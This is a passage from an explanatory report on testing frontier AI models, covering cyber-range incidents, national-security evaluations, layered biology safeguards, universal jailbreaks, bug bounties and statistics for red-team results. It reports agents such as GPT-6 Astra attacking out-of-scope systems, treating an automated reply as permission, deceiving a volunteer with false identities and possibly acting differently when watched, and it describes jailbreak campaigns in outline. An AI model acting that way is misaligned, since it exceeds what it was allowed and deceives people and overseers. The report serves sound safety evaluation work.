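The headline figure of 29.2% of runs seems to come from tests with the original instructions, so it probably doesn't measure how often GPT-6 Astra ignored an explicit ban. UK AISI then rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, and the model still occasionally completed attacks.

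How UK AISI answered requests for permission may also have affected the results. GPT-6 Astra often asked before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A human supervisor might have refused. But companies that leave agents to work unattended may give them equally vague replies, so the behaviour is still relevant.

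In UK AISI's view, the main limitation is that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and acted differently. It might have been more reckless because it thought no one could get hurt, or more careful because it suspected someone was watching. The institute thinks the model might attempt such attacks outside a simulation, but the tests cannot show how often it would.

### How much realism to give up

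Removing internet access is the simplest way to protect outsiders, but it can also make a model look less capable, which matters most when the model fails. GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy without the internet, so isolation did not hide its ability. GPT-5.6 Sol failed under the same conditions, and testers cannot tell from that result whether it would have succeeded with better resources.

Partial access can preserve some of the realism. On 16 October 2026 CAISI, by then renamed CAISSI, published ten voluntary practices with the US National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies recommend restricting agents to a strict list of approved network destinations and routing the traffic through a monitored gateway. They also recommend that testers set traps that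 reveal when an agent goes out of bounds, and check that their monitoring and shutdown systems work before restarting an agent after an incident.

A list of approved sites might not have prevented UK AISI's incident. The agents misused GitHub, which testers might well approve because it hosts so many security tools. Testers would also need to let agents download files from the site while blocking them from posting messages or submitting code. They could instead copy the tools into the test environment beforehand, but they would have to guess which ones a model will need, and a missing tool could keep the test from revealing a capability.

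Intruders often get into a network by persuading someone to trust them. This kind of deception is harder to simulate than software, because an isolated range has no real people to persuade. In UK AISI's incident, a real volunteer saw through the agent's false identities. That evidence is unusual, and testers cannot ethically collect more of it from people who have not agreed to take part. They could recruit people to play the staff of a simulated company, but people who know they are in a test may be more suspicious than employees on an ordinary working day.

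## Tests for international security risks

The difficulty of simulating people also affects tests for international security risks, which are loosely related. A model might help a government or an armed group acquire nuclear, radiological, chemical or biological weapons. It might help a company evade export controls, which restrict sales of sensitive goods and technology abroad. It might write material for an influence operation, a campaign to manipulate what people believe, often with a hidden sponsor. It might also give officials bad advice in a crisis and bring two countries closer to a war that neither wants. Testing for all of these risks requires experts in fields as different as nuclear warhead verification and propaganda research.

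### Why there is no standard test

In international security, whether an answer is harmful often depends on who asked for it. A list of suppliers with poor export records could help a smuggler find them or a bank avoid them. An article attacking a government may be ordinary journalism, or a foreign intelligence service may have ordered it under a false name. A tester who sees only the model's answer cannot tell these uses apart, because the text could be identical.

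Testers can rarely score a model's advice on international security by its outcome. If a model advises a minister to move troops to a border, the move might deter an attack or provoke one, and nobody can replay the crisis to see what would have happened otherwise. Testers could run war games and compare officials who have a model with officials who don't, but the umpires would still have to judge which decisions were wise.

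The effect of propaganda is easier to define than to detect. A study of a few hundred people would probably miss the effect of a message that changes the mind of one reader in 1,000, but if 10 million people read that message, it would sway 10,000 of them.

Classified knowledge causes a different problem, mostly in nuclear work. An official who knows whether a model's answer about a weapon is correct may not be allowed to tell the company. Even confirming that an answer is wrong could reveal classified information.

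### What experts found in GPT-4

Some of the specialists OpenAI invited to test GPT-4 examined whether it could help people seeking nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons. They put the same questions to the model and to ordinary search engines. OpenAI reports that GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, without making the information less accurate. It could locate hard-to-find public material and explain it to a non-expert. OpenAI thought this would be most useful to individuals and groups without scientific training.

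This was an early attempt to measure uplift, but OpenAI does not report how many questions the testers used. Gaulkin (2023) writes in *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do* that no one rigorously compared GPT-4's speed with that of other methods. The saving of several hours is therefore better read as an observation than a measurement.

The testers also found that GPT-4 could criticise a user's plan for acquiring materials and identify companies more likely to violate US export restrictions. But many answers were too vague or impractical to use, and some contained errors that could have delayed an attacker. Longer answers were more likely to be wrong, and the model repeated popular misconceptions about radioactivity. These errors would especially hinder untrained users, the group OpenAI expected to benefit most.

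A weapons programme also needs more than information. OpenAI noted that export controls and licensing rules often make the materials and equipment hard to get. John Burden, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, told Gaulkin that he was not sure research was the biggest obstacle, though he worried that a model could shorten the time it takes.

The testers concluded that GPT-4 could rival human propagandists in many areas, especially with a human editor. It suggested plausible ways to set two factions against each other and wrote realistic messages to a target when given the target's personal details. It also showed some skill at writing in favour of autocratic governments in several languages. Its tendency to invent facts made it less useful where reliability mattered.

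These findings describe the quality of the text, and OpenAI did not report showing the testers' material to an audience. It cited earlier research in which political appeals by models such as GPT-3 were nearly as persuasive as those written by people, and it expected GPT-4 to do better.

Lauren Kahn's test of GPT-4 came closest to addressing crisis risk. Kahn, a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, studied how AI could affect the chance of unintended conflict between countries. She told Gaulkin that she spent about 10 hours on the model, mostly with a version that lacked safety training. She considered disinformation, hacking and the corruption of data that military systems rely on, and asked whether the model was much more dangerous than Google. She "didn't think it was that scary". Ten hours was only enough for a first look at so many subjects, and Kahn valued the exercise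 mainly as exploration.

All these results are now dated. Ian Stewart, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, warned at the time that connecting such a model to the internet could create new dangers. It is unclear whether the testers had any tools for doing this, but by 2025 ChatGPT Agent could search the web.

### Tests of newer models

Some later tests measure refusals rather than capability. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes the company's own tests of whether Grok 4 refuses requests that would help someone develop chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons, including when users try to get around its safeguards. xAI also says it works to reduce the model's ability to distort public discourse. Neither xAI's description nor the introduction to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card contains expert findings on proliferation or propaganda as detailed as those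 on GPT-4.

DualChem is a chemistry benchmark designed for ambiguous requests. The data company Scale AI developed it in 2026 with CAISSI (formerly CAISI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Experts chose its 600 questions, and reviewers with doctorates checked them. Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They were generally about 50% accurate and the best reached about 67%, but these scores do not measure uplift.

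The results on judgement are more worrying. The models often disagreed with experts about how serious a question's harmful uses were. Even when a model recognised that a question could have a harmful use, it usually answered. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but they found no such pattern.

*IO Factory* (2026) simulates AI-enabled influence operations at scale. Simulation avoids exposing the public to propaganda, but it can estimate the effect on real people only if it represents their reactions accurately.

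### The nuclear partnership

In April 2024 Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that the NNSA tested Claude 3 Sonnet and later Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

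The NNSA's experts could compare Claude's answers with classified information and decide how much of what they learned Anthropic was allowed to know. Even if a company hires its own nuclear physicist, it cannot decide which secrets the physicist may share with its engineers.

The agency and the company then built a classifier that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into concerning and harmless ones. Anthropic describes the process:

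1. NNSA staff red-teamed Claude models in a secure environment for a year.
2. They used what they had learned to write a list of warning signs, at a level of classification that Anthropic's staff could see.
3. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
4. Anthropic used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial test prompts, some concerning and some harmless, and ran the classifier on them.
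5. The NNSA checked the results against the expected labels, and Anthropic refined the classifier and repeated the test.

Using artificial prompts protected Anthropic users' conversations and the NNSA's secrets. In the preliminary test, the classifier detected 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct.

These three figures also reveal the make-up of the test. If *h* is the share of prompts that were concerning, then:

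*0.962 = 0.948h + 1 × (1 − h)*

This gives *h* ≈ 0.73, so nearly three-quarters of the prompts were concerning. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the set had more than 300 prompts. If the published figures come from a set of about 300, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.7% of harmless conversations would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of those 80.

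Even a much lower false positive rate could matter in practice, because real conversations about building nuclear weapons are rare. Suppose that 10 in a million conversations were concerning and the classifier wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest. It would catch nine or ten of the concerning conversations and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Anthropic would then need a good way to sort through the flagged conversations.

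The classifier raised false alarms when Anthropic ran it on a portion of Claude's real traffic. Events in the Middle East led more people to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some harmless conversations about the news. Anthropic corrected these errors with a second system that reviews several flagged conversations together. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic red-teamers who did not know it was running, but those prompts were deliberately alarming, and someone with a real plan might be more discreet. Anthropic's announcement gives no accuracy figure for live traffic.

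Anthropic also did not say in the announcement how much help the NNSA's experts managed to get from Claude, so outsiders still cannot tell how serious the danger was. Anthropic could publicly describe the performance of the safeguard that the partnership produced. It said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build similar classifiers with the NNSA.

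### Government tests in classified settings

MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, announced on 5 May 2026, brought the number of developers with government testing agreements to five.

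NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes agreements that let CAISI test models before and after release, including in classified environments. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. Experts from other agencies can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. This should help with the problem of secret knowledge, since a nuclear specialist and a cybersecurity specialist with the right clearances can examine the same model.

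Testing was routine by then. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. NIST's announcement does not list the models, subjects or results, so it is unclear how many of the evaluations dealt with nuclear weapons or influence operations.

According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, in May the Department of Commerce removed a section of its website about the three new agreements without explanation, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials behind the instruction to stop publishing. CAISI was expected to continue testing internally.

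The halt was only partial. In July, CAISI and UK AISI published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and reported that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Khanna (2026), a member of Congress, cited that assessment in an August letter to the Commerce Secretary. He also cited reports that CAISI had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the administration had directed CAISI in its AI Action Plan to study the subject and publish evaluations where appropriate. Those results would have been useful evidence on influence operations.

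### The 2026 testing framework

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), that gave intelligence and security officials a larger role in testing AI models. It requires several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order forbids using these provisions to create a compulsory licence.

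The classified process covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was weak at computer intrusion but good at helping with nuclear procurement would not qualify under it. The accompanying framework may be broader. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework defines a covered model as closed-source, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define the last two terms.

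The administration completed the framework by its August deadline and chose not to publish it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials then went over it with a larger group of companies on 4 August. People briefed on the meetings told Axios that during the review period the models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed access logs and limited access for employees. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part in the review.

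Thirty days is about 21 working days, slightly more than the EU code's 20, but it is a maximum. Officials reportedly asked for models as close to release as possible, and testing that late leaves little time to fix serious problems. Officials would also need a helpful-only version to probe the model's capabilities.

The framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download and modify. Nolan (2026) observes in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that this excludes the Chinese models that worry Washington most, those from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Their developers would have little reason to volunteer for an American review, but the US government can test a published model without permission, as CAISI did with Kimi K3.

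### The case for secrecy and the case against

There are good reasons to keep some test materials secret. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that a detailed benchmark for cyberattacks could help malicious users measure and improve their own systems. The argument for secrecy is even stronger for tests about nuclear weapons, because the questions could reveal which facts matter. Secret questions also stay useful for longer, since developers cannot train their models on them. A commentary in Semafor adds that early testing may give the government a head start in cyber offence and defence, which it would want to keep private.

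The main objection is that outsiders cannot check whether officials test thoroughly or treat companies equally. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to publish the framework "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, argued that rules meant to protect the public do not work if only technology companies know them. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute worried instead that the government was creating a de facto licensing system. Smaller developers told Nolan that customers might prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

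In *CAISI Letter*, Senator Budd (2026) argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models help businesses avoid unsafe products. He supported a role for the National Security Agency and asked that CAISI be allowed to publish where possible.

The arguments for secrecy apply mainly to test questions and detailed results. According to The Next Web, the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework is not, so the government could publish the framework without declassifying anything. It could also disclose how long each test lasted, which version of the model officials tested and which kinds of risk they examined. Anthropic and the NNSA published their classifier's error rates but not the list of warning signs.

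Readers would still have to trust any score from a secret test. Reviewers who have security clearances and work for neither the developer nor the agency that ran the test could check a sample of the evaluations and publish their overall judgement. Experts with clearances are scarce, so such reviewers would be hard to find.

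## Testing the safeguards that are meant to stop misuse

The classifier that Anthropic built with the NNSA is a single layer of protection. Developers of the most capable models combine several, so that an attacker who gets past one still has to beat the rest. OpenAI relied on four for ChatGPT Agent, which it treated as High in biological capability:

- It trained the model to refuse all requests for help with biological weapons and to give only general answers about dual-use research, which has both peaceful and harmful uses.
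- Two filters checked the product's traffic. A fast classifier picked out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model then judged whether each response was safe to show.
- Automated systems and human reviewers monitored conversations for signs that someone was trying to create a biological threat.
- Staff could ban users and, in extreme cases, report them to law enforcement.

In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Teran compares OpenAI's rules to a traffic light. Red content has no legitimate purpose, so the product should always block it. Yellow content could help either a scientist or an attacker, and requests for it usually get a general answer. Green content is basic science. Yellow content is the hardest to police because a filter strict enough to stop every attacker would also hinder many researchers.

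OpenAI measured the layers separately. On difficult prompts from red-teamers with relevant doctorates, the model responded safely 87.9% of the time without any help from the filters. The fast classifier recognised 96.0% of biology conversations, and the reasoning model caught 83.8% of the dangerous material in a set of hard cases. If these figures applied to the same prompts and the layers failed independently, the share of prompts that led to a dangerous answer reaching the user would be:

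*0.121 × (1 − 0.960 × 0.838) ≈ 0.024*

That is about 2.4%, compared with 12.1% for the model alone. The true figure could be quite different, because OpenAI used different examples for each layer. An attacker who knows about the filters will also look for an input that gets past all the layers at once, so they may well fail together. The safeguards also affect honest users, since about a third of the reasoning model's alarms on the hard cases were false.

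An average failure rate also does not distinguish scattered failures from a reliable method of getting past the safeguards. OpenAI assumes in its threat model that someone trying to make a biological weapon would have to question the model repeatedly over weeks or months. If the safeguards missed 2.4% of answers at random, that person could not choose which ones, and each failed attempt might raise an alarm. With a universal jailbreak, the same person could ask whatever the project required and expect an answer.

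An attack that gets past the filters but garbles the answer is much less useful to a malicious user. The universal jailbreaks in UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) produced forbidden answers almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

### What each group found in ChatGPT Agent

Several groups tested ChatGPT Agent's biology safeguards before its release. Their results are easy to mix up, partly because one group had 16 specialists, who also made 16 submissions that were rated most serious.

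| Testers | Reported effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 16 specialists with biosafety-relevant doctorates | 179 submissions | 16 submissions above OpenAI's risk thresholds |
| FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation | 40 hours over two weeks | 3 partial weaknesses |
| UK AISI | Four rounds of attack and repair | 7 universal attacks |
| Novices without a background in biology | Two one-hour quizzes each | No large benefit from the product |

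The 16 specialists belonged to OpenAI's Red Teaming Network and had all taken part in earlier biosafety exercises. They considered 110 of their submissions unsafe and flagged another 69 for review, including 25 in which the model had been too cautious. For each of the 16 most serious submissions, OpenAI either fixed the cause or decided that its rules allowed the content. It does not say how many fell into each group, so the number of real failures is unclear. At least 94 submissions that the specialists considered unsafe fell below the company's thresholds. Some of these may have been minor, but the difference shows that the reported result depends heavily on the thresholds a developer chooses.

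Each of the three weaknesses FAR.AI found in ChatGPT Agent let an attacker get past some layers of safeguards, but not all. FAR.AI warned that the product relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and use of tools, which could become a single point of failure. But it also found ChatGPT Agent more resistant to biology jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a comparable way.

The novices were contractors with backgrounds in other sciences or in technical subjects. They took one quiz using search engines and other ordinary resources, and a second with ChatGPT Agent as well. On questions about one biological agent, the average score was 44.7% without ChatGPT Agent and 50.5% with it. On questions about another, the average was 37.8% without it and 36.9% with it. Each average came from 33 to 48 people, and OpenAI had designed the study to detect only a large effect.

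These scores reflect both the model's knowledge and its safeguards, so they cannot show which kept the benefit small. OpenAI also cites the quizzes as evidence that users could not assemble dangerous information from many harmless-looking questions. The quizzes are weak evidence for that, because participants had an hour, while OpenAI assumes weeks or months in its own threat model.

### UK AISI's work with OpenAI

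The seven universal attacks came from a longer project, which OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes. UK AISI began attacking the company's biology safeguards in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. Its team combined experts in AI red-teaming with experts in biosecurity. OpenAI gave them:

- unreleased prototypes of its safeguards
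- helpful-only versions of its models
- its internal rules on biological misuse
- the chain of thought of the models that monitor conversations
- tests with some protections switched off, including account bans, so that the team could examine others on their own.

The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI built special versions of the system to follow up on UK AISI's findings. By September, the work had produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. Some led OpenAI to change the product, and others to correct its policy enforcement or retrain its classifiers. OpenAI also kept the universal jailbreaks as a test set for later versions of its monitoring.

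Testing the complete product was especially useful because some of the faults were in how OpenAI had connected the parts, which left gaps in what the filters checked. A team that examined only the model or only the filters would probably have missed these faults.

According to OpenAI, UK AISI concluded that the full system had become substantially stronger. Towards the end of this period, finding a universal attack required sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. In ordinary use, those flags would probably have led to a ban before the attacker had a working method. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the institute had in-depth access but refers readers to the companies for the details. The public therefore knows the institute's conclusion mainly through OpenAI, whose safeguards were being tested.

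A simple calculation shows why the flags matter. Suppose each flag carries a 5% chance that OpenAI bans the account, and an attack takes 100 flags to develop. The chance of finishing on one account is:

*0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006*

That is less than 1%, but someone who returned with a new account after every ban would lose only about five accounts on average. The protection therefore depends on whether OpenAI can recognise a banned user who returns. OpenAI says it has measures for this, but it does not report how well they work.

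OpenAI tested its bans by sending red-teamers' traffic through its enforcement process for two days. Every active tester ended up in the queue for human review, and staff then banned their accounts. This is good evidence that the process catches people who ask for dangerous material all day, but weaker evidence that it catches someone who asks occasionally. OpenAI also does not say how long the bans took, although Teran considers the speed of detection and response perhaps the most critical open question.

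### Why the tests can mislead in both directions

UK AISI's special access probably made the safeguards look weaker than they would be against most attackers. The team could read the monitors' reasoning, knew what the rules did and didn't allow, and could fail any number of times without losing an account. OpenAI thinks a malicious user without this access and expertise would have a much harder time finding some of the weaknesses.

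Other conditions made the safeguards look stronger. UK AISI had a few months, while attackers can keep trying for as long as the product is available. Attackers can also share what they learn, and they need only one method that works. In tests of ChatGPT Agent, UK AISI and CAISI worked from specific queries that OpenAI supplied, but an attacker may want something those queries don't cover.

These biases do not necessarily cancel out. For a lone novice, the testers' advantages probably matter more, so the tests are likely to exaggerate the danger. A well-funded group with its own AI specialists might make up for much of the information it lacks, and its extra time could then matter more.

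### Find, repair and test again

UK AISI and OpenAI worked in a cycle that other testers and developers also use. The testers report a weakness in enough detail for the developer to reproduce it, and the developer repairs it. The testers then attack the new version to check the repair and look for other weaknesses.

If a developer blocks only the reported input, a slightly different one may still work. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a broader response. US CAISI and UK AISI tested several versions of the company's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that detect and block jailbreaks, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. After they found a sophisticated universal jailbreak, Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness.

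Anthropic gave the institutes much the same access as OpenAI did, and also let them see the classifiers' scores as they worked. The teams were in contact daily during critical phases. Anthropic found that a sustained partnership could uncover more complex weaknesses than a single evaluation. Anthropic does not report how many attacks there were or how many hours they took, so readers cannot compare its safeguards with OpenAI's.

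Testers cannot always confirm that a developer's fixes work. When UK AISI tested the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it developed a universal jailbreak in six hours of expert work. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber query that OpenAI had provided, including in longer tasks where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then made several changes, but the version it gave UK AISI for the retest had a configuration problem, so the institute could not check whether the final safeguards worked. UK AISI has no regulatory power, according to a New York Times report in The Indian Express, so it could not have required a successful retest before the release.

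OpenAI had other evidence for GPT-5.5. In separate campaigns by outside red-teamers, the final safeguards blocked all the serious cyber jailbreaks that OpenAI had verified. In biology, persistent experts got the model itself to give forbidden help, but the filter made up for this by detecting the most important of these jailbreaks. Blocking known attacks is easier than blocking new ones, however, and UK AISI's retest would have covered both.

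Developers now use automation to search for more weaknesses between rounds. For GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours (about 80 years) of computing on a single A100 AI chip to look for universal jailbreaks. It planned to keep searching after release, and to reproduce, fix and retest any jailbreaks that people reported.

UK AISI still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing up to launch, according to Penligent, a security vendor that summarised OpenAI's system card. It developed some of them within hours, though with extensive access. Automation also helps attackers. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

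OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and attributes this partly to new training methods. It bases this claim on its own offline tests and on internal and external red-teaming. The improvement is plausible after so many rounds of fixes, but Astra could still have serious weaknesses even if it is better than Sol, since UK AISI broke Sol's safeguards in every round.

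The cycle is most useful before a release. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that UK AISI did not get to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its launch in September 2026. A later test could still find problems, but people would already be using the model. Anthropic gave access only to selected US organisations, which reduced the number of people who could exploit a weakness in the meantime.

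### Prizes for biology jailbreaks

OpenAI also offers rewards for finding universal jailbreaks after release. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to find one prompt that made ChatGPT Agent answer ten biological and chemical safety questions, starting from a clean chat. It offered $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answered using several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered the same rewards but required that the winning prompt not trigger moderation.

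For these programmes, OpenAI invited trusted biology red-teamers and considered applications from people with experience in AI red-teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk. In 2025, applicants had to describe their record and submit a 150-word plan. Those it accepted signed a non-disclosure agreement covering their prompts, the model's answers and all their findings.

In April 2026 OpenAI opened a similar programme for GPT-5.5, again with a top prize of $25,000. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the questions to five and limited the challenge to the model in Codex Desktop, a version of OpenAI's coding agent. It no longer listed a fixed reward for using several prompts, though OpenAI could still make smaller awards for partial success. Testing ran from 28 April to 27 July, according to Cyber Security News' *GPT‑5.5 Bio Bug Bounty to Strengthen Advanced AI Capabilities*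 (2026).

Before that period ended, OpenAI (2026) turned the prize into a permanent private programme, added GPT-5.6 and doubled the top reward to $50,000 for both models. OpenAI did not say in its announcement whether anyone had won. The increase might mean that nobody had, but OpenAI could also have wanted to attract more or better applicants.

The challenge targets a much narrower set of attacks than those that could do serious harm. Suppose a prompt worked on 90% of forbidden questions, and success on one question did not affect the others. It would clear a set of ten questions only about 35% of the time, and a set of five about 59% of the time. Such a prompt would be extremely useful to an attacker but would often fail the challenge. An attacker could also do serious harm without qualifying for the top prize by using a different prompt for each stage of a project, or by finding a weakness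 in a product outside the programme.

The reward may also be too small for the work. A researcher who expects to spend 100 hours on the challenge, with a 10% chance of winning, would earn an average of $25 an hour from a $25,000 prize or $50 an hour from a $50,000 one. Both figures are well below what most of Murgia's interviewees earned, and their pay didn't depend on what they found.

An unclaimed prize could mean that the safeguards are strong or that few capable people tried. It is hard to tell which unless OpenAI also publishes how many people took part, how long they spent and how close they came. A successful claim would be much clearer evidence because it would prove that at least one such jailbreak existed, but the non-disclosure agreement would stop the winner from announcing it.

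### How long a safeguard takes to break

By December 2025, UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. The May 2026 report in The Indian Express likewise describes major safety gaps in every leading model the institute had tested, including Claude and Gemini. Since finding a weakness no longer distinguishes one model from another, UK AISI also records how long its experts take to find one.

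| Reported | Safeguards under attack | Expert time |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Biology, earlier model | 10 minutes |
| December 2025 | Biology, model released six months later | More than 7 hours |
| December 2025 | Biology, one unnamed model | About 5 hours |
| December 2025 | Other harmful subjects, same unnamed model | About 10 minutes |
| April 2026 | Cyber, GPT-5.5 | 6 hours |

UK AISI considers the increase from 10 minutes to more than seven hours, about fortyfold, real progress. But the two times measure different kinds of work, because the testers used an already public attack on the earlier model and had to develop a new one for the later model. Much of the increase may therefore come from the developer fixing known vulnerabilities, which is worthwhile but which a determined attacker would probably expect.

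Progress has also been uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Xander Davies, who leads UK AISI's red team, reports that some developers' latest models took about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours. The gap between biology and other subjects within the same model was even larger, because companies had concentrated on a narrow set of biological requests. The six hours needed to break GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards suggest that this effort has since spread to cybersecurity, though UK AISI's access may have differed between the tests.

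More capable models are not necessarily more resistant to attack. UK AISI used data from a public attack competition to compare models' resistance with their scores on a science benchmark. The scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The institute thinks investment in defences matters far more than capability.

Davies calls the time needed to break a model a "pretty rough metric". One reason is that each figure usually describes one team's search, and luck can greatly affect how long a search takes. The testers also improve with practice, so if they need six hours for each of two successive models, the second may still have better safeguards. UK AISI expects a novice would take far longer than its experts to develop an attack like the seven-hour one, but it has not published a figure for novices.

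Clymer and colleagues' method for estimating uplift includes how long safeguards delay an attacker, so a figure in hours is convenient, but it can be misleading. Seven hours is a trivial delay in a project that takes months, and someone who has found a universal jailbreak can reuse it until the developer fixes the weakness. The safeguards help much more if most people cannot find the jailbreak at all, or if the developer bans them while they are looking.

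Refusal rates measure how a model responds when nobody makes a sustained effort to break it, so a model could score well and still have a universal jailbreak that an expert could find in an afternoon. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts and responded correctly to 99% of safe ones. The best models in the comparison, which combined refusals with filters, refused more than 90% of the high-risk prompts.

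For a product that bans users, the number of moderation flags an attack triggers may be more informative than the hours it takes to develop. A method that an expert develops in six hours, triggering 500 flags along the way, would be hard to discover on an ordinary account. The AI developer would have little warning of one that takes 60 hours but raises no flags. UK AISI considered flags in its final view of OpenAI's biology safeguards, but OpenAI described the count only as "a large number".

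## What a finding proves and what its absence does not

Once an expert has checked a dangerous answer and the developer has reproduced it, they have proved that the model can give it. CAISI needed only one working attack to prove that an intruder could take over a ChatGPT Agent session. If its team had tried for a month and failed, OpenAI would have learned that the attack was hard for that team to find, but the flaw could still have existed. More failed attempts would have made the flaw less likely but could not have ruled it out.

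*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes red-teaming that looks for examples of harmful behavior as a type of "existence proof". It can reveal problems nobody had thought to look for, and it requires no statistics. But a confirmed finding applies only to the version, settings and tools that the testers used. It doesn't show how often the model would give the harmful answer or whether that answer would make anyone more able to cause harm.

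Failed attempts are also evidence, because they limit how common a weakness can be.

### How much a run of failures shows

If a weakness has a chance *p* of appearing on each attempt, the chance that *n* independent attempts all miss it is *(1 − p)ⁿ*.

To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with *n* failures, set this expression equal to 5% and solve for *p*. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so when *p* is small the answer is roughly:

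*p ≈ 3/n*

If *n* independent attempts all fail to find a weakness, the 95% upper limit on *p*, the chance that a single attempt finds it, is about *3/n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If *p* were higher than that, there would have been less than a 5% chance that every attempt would have failed to find it.

Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that drug regulators require it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing medical studies, warns that a trial with no recorded side effects does not prove a drug harmless. It recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. Readers of a system card could ask similar questions about a red team.

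*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI models. The table gives Kaur's figures for the chance that a test finds nothing when the weakness exists.

| True rate of the weakness | 250 attempts | 2,100 attempts | 10,000 attempts | Attempts needed to cut the chance to about 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 299 |
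| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 12.2% | Under 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 29,956 |

The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts. That is enough to reliably detect a weakness that appears once in 100 attempts, but far too few for one that appears once in 10,000.

Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, nevertheless rejects the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. Suppose a developer claims to have halved a model's rate of harmful answers from 1% to 0.5%. A run of 520 prompts without a harmful answer is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate, which is good evidence for the claim. A run with one harmful answer would still favour the lower rate, because a model with a 1% rate would usually give about five. If the claim were a fall from 0.1% to 0.05%, a clean run would be only 1.3 times as likely at the lower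 rate, which is almost no evidence for the claim.

### A worked example

In an invented example, ten testers each make 40 attempts to get one kind of forbidden help from a model, and none succeeds. If the 400 attempts are independent, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is about 3/400, or 0.75%.

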